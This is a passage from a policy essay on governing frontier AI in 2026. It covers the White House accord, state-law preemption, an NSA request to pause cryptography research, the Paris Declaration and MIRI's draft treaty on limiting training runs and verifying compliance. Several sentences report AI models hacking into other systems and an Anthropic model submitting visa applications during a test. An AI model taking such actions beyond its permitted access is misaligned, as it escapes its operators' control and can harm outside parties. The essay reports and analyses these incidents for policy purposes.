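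Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing such controls. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. If a future chip had one that only the US government could use, China would have good reason to avoid that chip, and the control would apply mainly to America's allies and its own companies.

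## The 2026 White House accord and international talks

The United States uses law to limit the computing power of Chinese laboratories, but it has no federal statute on what American laboratories may build. The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI).

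Officials have declined to ask for more legal power over AI in this case, though people who fear abuse usually imagine officials who want it. The worry here is that nobody can make the companies keep their promises. But the same officials have also pressured the companies in private.

### What the companies promised

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

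- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that models do not hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee all this work.

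The clause on hacking followed the summer's accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four such cases by the time of the accord, and that Meta had disclosed a similar incident.

On paper, the accord covers more of a model's life cycle than the EU's AI Act, which may not apply to tests before a model goes on the market. But it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. The auditor checks only whether the company's controls work as intended. If those controls reveal that a model can help design a pathogen, the company decides whether that is a problem and what would fix it.

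The accord creates no regulator or penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accepted that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

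A company that falsely claimed to comply might be sued for deceiving its customers or shareholders, but one that openly withdrew would risk only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

### Deadlines and auditors

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on the deadlines below, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

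| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The pledges remain voluntary. The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors' reports have no deadline. The companies also write their own minimum standards. The White House says only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

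The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then audits them. The developer could also limit the audit to a few minor risks, and customers might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in strict standards for auditors. But accountants adopted conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the same problem, and an AI company has at least as much to gain from a friendly auditor as a bank does.

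### Overriding state laws

American states have passed binding rules on AI while Congress has not. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law.

The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race with China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December the president signed an executive order to protect companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

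A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so this order relied on indirect pressure. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

The administration has also published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a plan for Congress that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator. In July, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still described the plan as a proposal. Congress has not preempted state AI laws since, and the new Democratic majorities are unlikely to do so on the administration's terms.

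A start-up would struggle to follow 50 states' definitions of a serious incident, and a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. These are good reasons for a single federal standard, but the framework would not create a federal body to enforce one. If Congress overrode California's law without replacing it, the companies' main remaining safety duties in the United States would be promises that no court can enforce.

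State laws also protect against abuse by the federal government. California's attorney general can bring a case against a company that the White House favours, and the president cannot stop it. But state officials can also abuse an AI law, and a company that sells nationwide is exposed to this risk in all 50 states.

### The administration's reasons

Officials mainly cite competition with China as their reason for avoiding binding rules. Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". On the day of the accord, he again said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

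Officials also reject rules made by international bodies. At a summit in India in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued for "real AI sovereignty" instead of global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Supporters can also point out that the accord already exists. Six competitors agreed on it within months of the summer's accidents, while a world agreement could take years and might never include China. This is a good reason to sign the accord but a poor reason to stop there, since a voluntary promise does not prevent Congress from legislating or diplomats from negotiating.

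### The case against deregulating to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the race argument by asking whether a country that gives up safety rules to move faster becomes more secure. He calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions.

The first is that a lead will last. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. A country would give up its safeguards for an advantage that might disappear within a year.

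The second assumption is that regulation greatly slows innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies because uncertainty about liability discourages investment. Most of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, where a review found generally small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is useful, but a limit on factory emissions does not delay a car company's next model the way a mandatory waiting period could delay an AI company's.

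The third is that speed without safeguards improves national security. Abiri expects deregulation to leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term. Later, he argues, frontier models could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, work that once required a state laboratory. In the long term, competing states might deploy systems they cannot control because each fears that the other will do so first.

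The title refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower could attack the other and survive. Suppose the United States and China each drop a safety test that takes two months. Both then release their next model two months earlier without the test, and neither gains on the other. In the two-state example, this is the outcome where both states race.

### How much delay can a leader afford?

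The best reply to Abiri is that the American lead may now be larger, and worth more, than his figures suggest. His figures predate the latest chip rules, and some forecasters expect Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. Even a few months could matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader could use its advantage to widen the gap.

Delays can also add up. Suppose an American laboratory is nine months ahead of a Chinese one, and each releases an equally large improvement every six months. If a safety rule adds three months to every American release, the lead is gone after three releases. If the rule adds only two weeks, the American laboratory is still seven and a half months ahead after three releases. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to long delays but a weak one to short tests. The loss would also be smaller than in this example if Chinese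 developers learn partly from American models, because slower American releases would slow them too.

The reach objection applies to Abiri as well, because AI spreads rapidly. If a Chinese company can match a dangerous American model within months and publish its own for anyone to download, an American rule against releasing such models only postpones the danger. Some of the safeguards he wants to keep would still help, because they protect people from misuse of any model. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, can refuse an order for a dangerous virus without knowing whether the customer used an American or a Chinese model.

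Abiri makes a strong case that dropping all safeguards is a bad way to seek security, though he does not show that every safeguard is worth the delay. But the race argument gives the administration little reason to oppose a law containing only the accord's commitments. Six leading companies have agreed, with the president's approval, that they can monitor their models and hire auditors while competing with China. If they intend to keep their promises, a legal duty to do so should hardly slow them.

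Some companies would accept more than that. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft can afford such tests more easily than a small developer can, but its position is hard to reconcile with the idea that binding rules would cripple the American industry.

### The request to pause cryptography research

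The administration has made some demands of the companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first official "action" in October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force told laboratories to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). None of the accord's four commitments requires reporting incidents to the government.

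A more serious intervention became public on 3 December, when the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency was alarmed because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they might with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

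OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company agreed to one. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

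OpenAI had already restricted this research in mid-November, when its chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", Faisal reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company was following the NSA's request or its own judgement, which is one of the difficulties with informal pressure.

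The request was probably reasonable. Banks and hospitals need years to replace their encryption, and nobody can take back a method of breaking it once it is public. But a private request gives a court very little to review. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it had to send letters that named a statute, and the company could challenge them. A company that receives a phone call from an intelligence agency has to guess what will happen if it refuses.

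The people involved make that guess harder. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is the director of national intelligence and oversees the NSA. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not use threats to make private companies punish or suppress speech the officials dislike. A company must prove there was a threat to benefit from that ruling, and a company that complies quietly will never sue.

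The NSA has tried to restrain cryptographers before. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing papers on encryption might break export law. Four years later, a study group that included the agency's top lawyer recommended that academics voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, and some did. That arrangement was public, so researchers could argue about it and refuse to take part.

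VandeHei goes further and says that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several of them. He thinks this is sensible and says no other federal agency has the skills to do it. His account names no officials or models. If it is right, the government already decides whether some models reach the public, although the president's June order on testing did not authorise mandatory licensing. Companies would then face much of the burden of a licensing law without its published criteria or right of appeal.

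### Appeals to the United Nations

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and other groups, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI and exclude military uses, which the EU's AI Act also exempts.

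Neither body can bind a state or a company. The panel also has no right to inspect a model, so its experts depend on what laboratories choose to reveal. The panel could still be useful. The UN's climate panel has no legal power either, but its reports gave governments a shared account of the science before they negotiated treaties, even though they disagreed about policy.

The United States has opposed the UN's role. At the UN in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can work without American support, but most of the strongest models are American.

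Some pressure for international action has come from inside the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The letter does not bind the government or the signatories' employers. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives also urged the UN to act on 23 September, the day the Security Council met to discuss AI.

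Unlike the UN's AI bodies, the Security Council can impose duties on every member state, including states that did not vote for them. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could in theory similarly require every state to regulate frontier laboratories, which would answer part of the reach objection while leaving national parliaments to write the laws. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council can bind them only if both allow it.

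### The United States, China and the Paris Declaration

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment without inspections, and neither country can enforce it in court. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal was unlikely to appeal to a US administration already hostile to global governance.

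The two countries have since also agreed on the American-backed Carolina Principles, which all members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed at a meeting in North Carolina in September 2026. The principles encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and work closely with companies. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from the same meeting, opens with the benefits of AI for industry and economic growth. The principles are not binding, and the G20's leaders are due to adopt them formally in Florida this month. China endorsed them while requiring companies to file their chatbots with the state before release, so the principles evidently do not constrain it much.

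On 9 November, a smaller group of nine governments and nine companies promised more in a signed declaration, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces in full. The governments include France, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

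Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed both the Paris Declaration and the White House accord. In Paris, developers committed to building ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, when the public is least likely to notice a problem. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse. The declaration has no penalties. If OpenAI refused to stop a dangerous training run in Texas, none of the nine governments could order it to stop.

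## A draft treaty to limit AI training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, have drafted an agreement that, unlike the Paris Declaration, would oblige governments to stop dangerous training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles, each with a commentary. The drafters want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds it with present methods. The drafters admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

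Scher and colleagues start from the reach objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that nearly every other country joins.

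### Limits on training

The draft counts the operations used in training, as the EU's AI Act does, but it sets much lower thresholds.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from inspectors; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical AI and self-driving cars |
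| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above it. People could keep using those models, partly because anyone can download many of them and nobody can recall the copies.

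Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids a weakness of the Sanders–Casar bill, under which officials would have to judge on how many tasks a model can match humans.

### Registering and monitoring chips

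Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, move it to a declared site and register it. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

The limit of 16 is based on how long training would take. A cluster of that size, running at half its full speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster could therefore complete a small, legal training run but would be too slow for a banned one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

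Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use, or rerun a declared job to see whether the operator had described it truthfully. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would let them run a finished model but make it hard to train a large one, because training requires chips to exchange much more data. If inspectors could not verify how a site used its chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

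The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Finding older chips would take longer. The drafters' timetable allows one day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s and ten days for those above 1,000, but two years for the smallest. The two-year period is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in their text.

### Limits on research

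A cap on computation would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

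An international technical body would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this oversight is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

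### The national laws each member would need

A treaty binds states, so each member would need its own laws to bind companies and individuals. The draft requires members to ban the same training and research at home, assign an agency to oversee researchers, and pass any statutes needed to punish violations. They would also have to protect whistleblowers and cancel contract terms that silence them.

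The treaty would therefore supplement legislation. The United States would still need a statute to give a company in Texas an enforceable duty to obey the limit. But without the treaty, that statute would not restrict a laboratory in Shenzhen, and neither country could inspect the other's data centres. Earlier treaties worked the same way. Congress passed a statute in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies and citizens, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

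Officials can misuse a law that implements a treaty, just as they can misuse any other law. American prosecutors used the 1998 chemical weapons act against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover such a local crime. An AI statute could invite similar overreach if it defines AI too broadly. Scher and colleagues concede that their own definition may be too broad and should exclude things like spellcheckers.

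The research ban would raise a harder problem in the United States, where it might conflict with the First Amendment. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the secrecy rule violates the First Amendment.

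### Who would control the treaty

An Executive Council would run the coalition. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would act only when both agreed. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions.

The American and Chinese governments would have a great deal of power over the others. Suppose a start-up in Lyon wanted to train a general chatbot with 5 × 10²² operations. It would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse or demand changes. France would have no vote unless the Council later admitted it. The drafters defend this arrangement by saying it reflects who leads in AI, but it would let the two governments hold back other countries' AI industries in the name of safety.

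### States that refuse or leave

Members would not normally sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to bombing a data centre. Any member could take them on "credible evidence" that someone was working towards superintelligence. That member would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory.

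The drafters hope that the threat of force would make its use unnecessary. They point to the long campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which included sanctions, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, and air strikes in 2025. But evidence that seems credible to one government can be wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, it could not condemn an attack by the United States or China without the attacker's agreement. A country outside the treaty would not have to accept an attack as lawful, and one with nuclear weapons might retaliate.

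A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. A great power that wanted to leave to race would be unlikely to comply, so the clause would mainly give the remaining members a justification for sanctions or force.

### Which losses of control are reversible

One of the drafters, Peter Barnett, later asked whether governments could still adopt such a treaty if they waited. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts these into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

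| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | Too many existing chips to track; too many chip factories | |
| Training thresholds | | Training across scattered sites; failed research limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, including models that improve by "thinking" for longer |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself |
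| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states | |

Most of the reversible problems are political, while all of the nearly irreversible ones are technical. A parliament that rejects inspections this year can accept them next year, but nobody can unlearn an algorithm. A dangerous model is just as hard to get rid of, because a few chips can run it, even though training it may take 10,000 or more, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage. No method exists for proving to a rival that a developer has deleted every copy.

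Barnett concludes that governments should prepare now, because nobody will know in advance when it has become too late. He wants them to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, develop monitoring devices and talk to one another. Unlike the treaty, these steps would not stop any AI development. His ratings are one researcher's judgements, without probabilities or dates, but his case for preparing early is convincing.

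The draft relies on existing models being safe to run. In 2025 the drafters thought that these models were not obviously capable of speeding up research on superintelligence by much. If Amodei is right that AI now helps to build its successors, this reliance is a problem. Inspectors would also have to check what finished models were doing, which is harder and more intrusive, and a ban on research by people would miss a growing share of the work.

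### How quickly a threshold loses its force

If the computation needed for a given ability falls r-fold every year, a k-fold fall takes t years, where rᵗ = k, so t = ln k ÷ ln r. If the yearly fall is 3-fold, a 100-fold fall takes ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If the yearly fall is 60-fold, it takes about 1.1 years.

These two rates are the ends of the range Barnett cites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2-fold to 6-fold, from a 2024 study.

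| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a 100-fold fall | Time for a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Suppose training a model with certain abilities takes 10²⁶ operations today. If that number fell 100-fold, a developer would need 10²⁴ operations, which the draft would allow with approval. If it fell 10,000-fold, training would take 10²² operations, which a group with 16 H100s could run in a week without telling anyone.

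The research limits are meant to prevent this, and the cap on computation might also help. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from switching to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and from better balancing a model's size with its training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a ban on large runs would remove much of their benefit. However, part of this evidence is extrapolated.

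Estimates of the speed of progress also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly gain in ability for a fixed amount of computation at between 0.1 and 1.6 units on the paper's own scale. A treaty therefore could not safely fix its thresholds for a decade. The draft lets the head of the technical body change them immediately in an urgent case, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

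### How a government could cheat

A government can hide AI work more easily than a company can, most obviously in military data centres, because it can close a site to visitors and imprison people who talk about it. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sensitive sites. This is narrower than the national-security exemption in the EU's AI Act, since the army would still have to declare its large clusters and show that it was not training banned models on them. But inspectors would have the least access where a secret project was most likely. Barnett points out that this would be a problem even if every government were honest, because rivals could not confirm that a closed site was complying with the treaty.

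A government that expected a treaty might also stockpile chips before it took effect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. The 4.5 million chips with no identified owner are not necessarily hidden, since Epoch relies on public sources and intelligence agencies know more. But a secret project would not need many of them. By the drafters' figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in just over a day and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

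Hiding 10,000 working chips would be harder than buying them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of that size from their buildings, heat and power lines. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Finding fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a cluster on the seabed.

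A classified research programme would need fewer chips and leave less physical evidence. But it would still need skilled people, and a rival might notice if dozens of well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking compliance with research limits, including methods for detecting secret projects, and names loss of privacy as one of their drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

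A member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection of a site there. That country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it would face no more than 20 such inspections a year. If it had one secret data centre among 100 equally suspicious buildings, 20 inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. In the two-state example with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, racing against a restrained rival gains a state 1 point, so at those odds the penalty for cheating would have to exceed 5 points to deter it. Satellite images and informants would improve the odds by ruling out most of the buildings.

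### What happened with biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, then broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators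 later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. Its inspectors were evidently much better at checking what governments declared than at finding what they hid. Members declare their weapons and factories, and inspectors verify their destruction. By July 2023 members had destroyed every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. But Syria joined in 2013, handed over about 1,300 tonnes and kept some capability. International investigators found its government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack.

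| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine checks | None | Inspections of declared sites | Continuous monitoring of large chip clusters |
| Inspection of a suspected site | None | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it | Goes ahead only if the United States and China both agree |
| Response to cheating | Complaint to the Security Council | Sanctions, or referral to the UN | Sanctions, or force by any member |

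The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspections, because the Soviet Union had collapsed by 1997 and many armies no longer thought chemical weapons were very useful. Even so, the biological convention shows that a signature means little when nobody can check compliance. AI chips are closer to the chemical case, since a large data centre is easier to see than a laboratory growing bacteria. Research on algorithms is closer to the biological case, because small teams can do it in ordinary buildings and much of it resembles lawful work.

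The draft treaty models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them much easier to block. China could veto an inspection of a Chinese army base, and the United States could veto one in Nevada. The draft even makes an inspection harder to approve than an air strike, which a member could carry out on its own judgement. Copying the chemical convention's voting rule would fix this, although both governments might then refuse to sign. No member has ever used that convention's challenge inspections, so even with a better rule, inspections might rarely happen.

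The draft would also require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This would have helped in the Soviet case, where a defector exposed the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, though the convention promised him no protection.

### Would the treaty give states too much power?

The usual answer to this objection appears in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would be "a drop in the bucket" compared with everything else governments regulate. It adds that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that the proposed ban would also apply to governments, so it would not transfer superintelligence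 from companies to the state.

National AI laws rarely limit the army that protects the government, whereas the treaty would cover military laboratories and let foreigners check them. If it worked, it would also prevent the coups that Davidson and his co-authors fear from anyone who controlled a superintelligence. But it would do little about weaker AI, because the draft allows members to run existing models. A government could go on using them to watch cameras and search records.

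Monitoring chips fits the "drop in the bucket" argument fairly well. The United States already stations inspectors in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses, and few people would object to cameras in a data centre that holds thousands of H100s. But the monitoring might have to expand. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to keep the same level of protection. At 60-fold a year, it would have to do so in about eight months. Soon afterwards it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer machines morally undesirable, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research.

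Monitoring AI researchers is hard to justify by comparison with a chemical weapons ban, which restricts work that hardly any civilian wants to do. Research on more capable or efficient AI is a normal part of computer science, and about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Under the draft, some of them would have to answer questions from foreign officials, and the authorities would record where they worked. Teaching a prohibited method could be a crime. Researchers could ask the technical body which topics were allowed, but they would have no right to appeal the answer. A government that wanted to silence a computer scientist who criticized it could say that their work was too close to prohibited research.

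Scher and colleagues are more candid about this than the website, and accept that governments could abuse the powers to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people in a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear sites, restricts nuclear research and spies on people, including Americans. These precedents show that the new powers are not unusual, but the NSA's secret collection of phone records gives little reason to trust governments with them.

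Whether the drafters' answer succeeds depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept interviews with scientists to prevent a permanent dictatorship or human extinction, but someone who thinks it is unlikely this century would see a large increase in state power for almost no benefit. The drafters suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, but they put few of these into the text apart from the whistleblower rules. Those rules would protect an official who reported a hidden data centre, but probably not one who revealed that the government was using AI inspections to harass its critics.

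### Belfield's four institutions

Other researchers want international control of AI without stopping its development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed four institutions that governments could build up over years or decades:

- national rules for the largest training runs, which might eventually include approval in advance;
- an International AI Agency to harmonise these rules and monitor whether countries enforce them;
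- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips;
- a project led by the United States, in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together.

Belfield's plan also depends on national legislation, since the agency would have nothing to monitor until countries had passed their own rules. The chip agreement would rely on the scarcity of suppliers, as current US export controls do, but would offer excluded countries a way to qualify. His threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training. He expected the threshold to rise.

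Belfield compared the joint allied project with leaving frontier AI to private companies and with a project run by one government. He ranked the national project worst for the risk of misuse and the allied one best. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project spent public money on the atomic bomb without most of Congress knowing. A president would find it harder to keep such a secret from several allied governments and a group of investors. But Belfield also ranked the allied project as the least feasible of the three, and less secure than a national one.

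Belfield's own account of how it would work weakens this check. He expects the US government to make the final decisions and only inform or consult the allies, and the computers would be in the United States, guarded by its security services. Allies that objected could withdraw their money, researchers and chipmaking expertise. But he admits that those in East Asia rely on the United States for defence against China, so they might not dare to.

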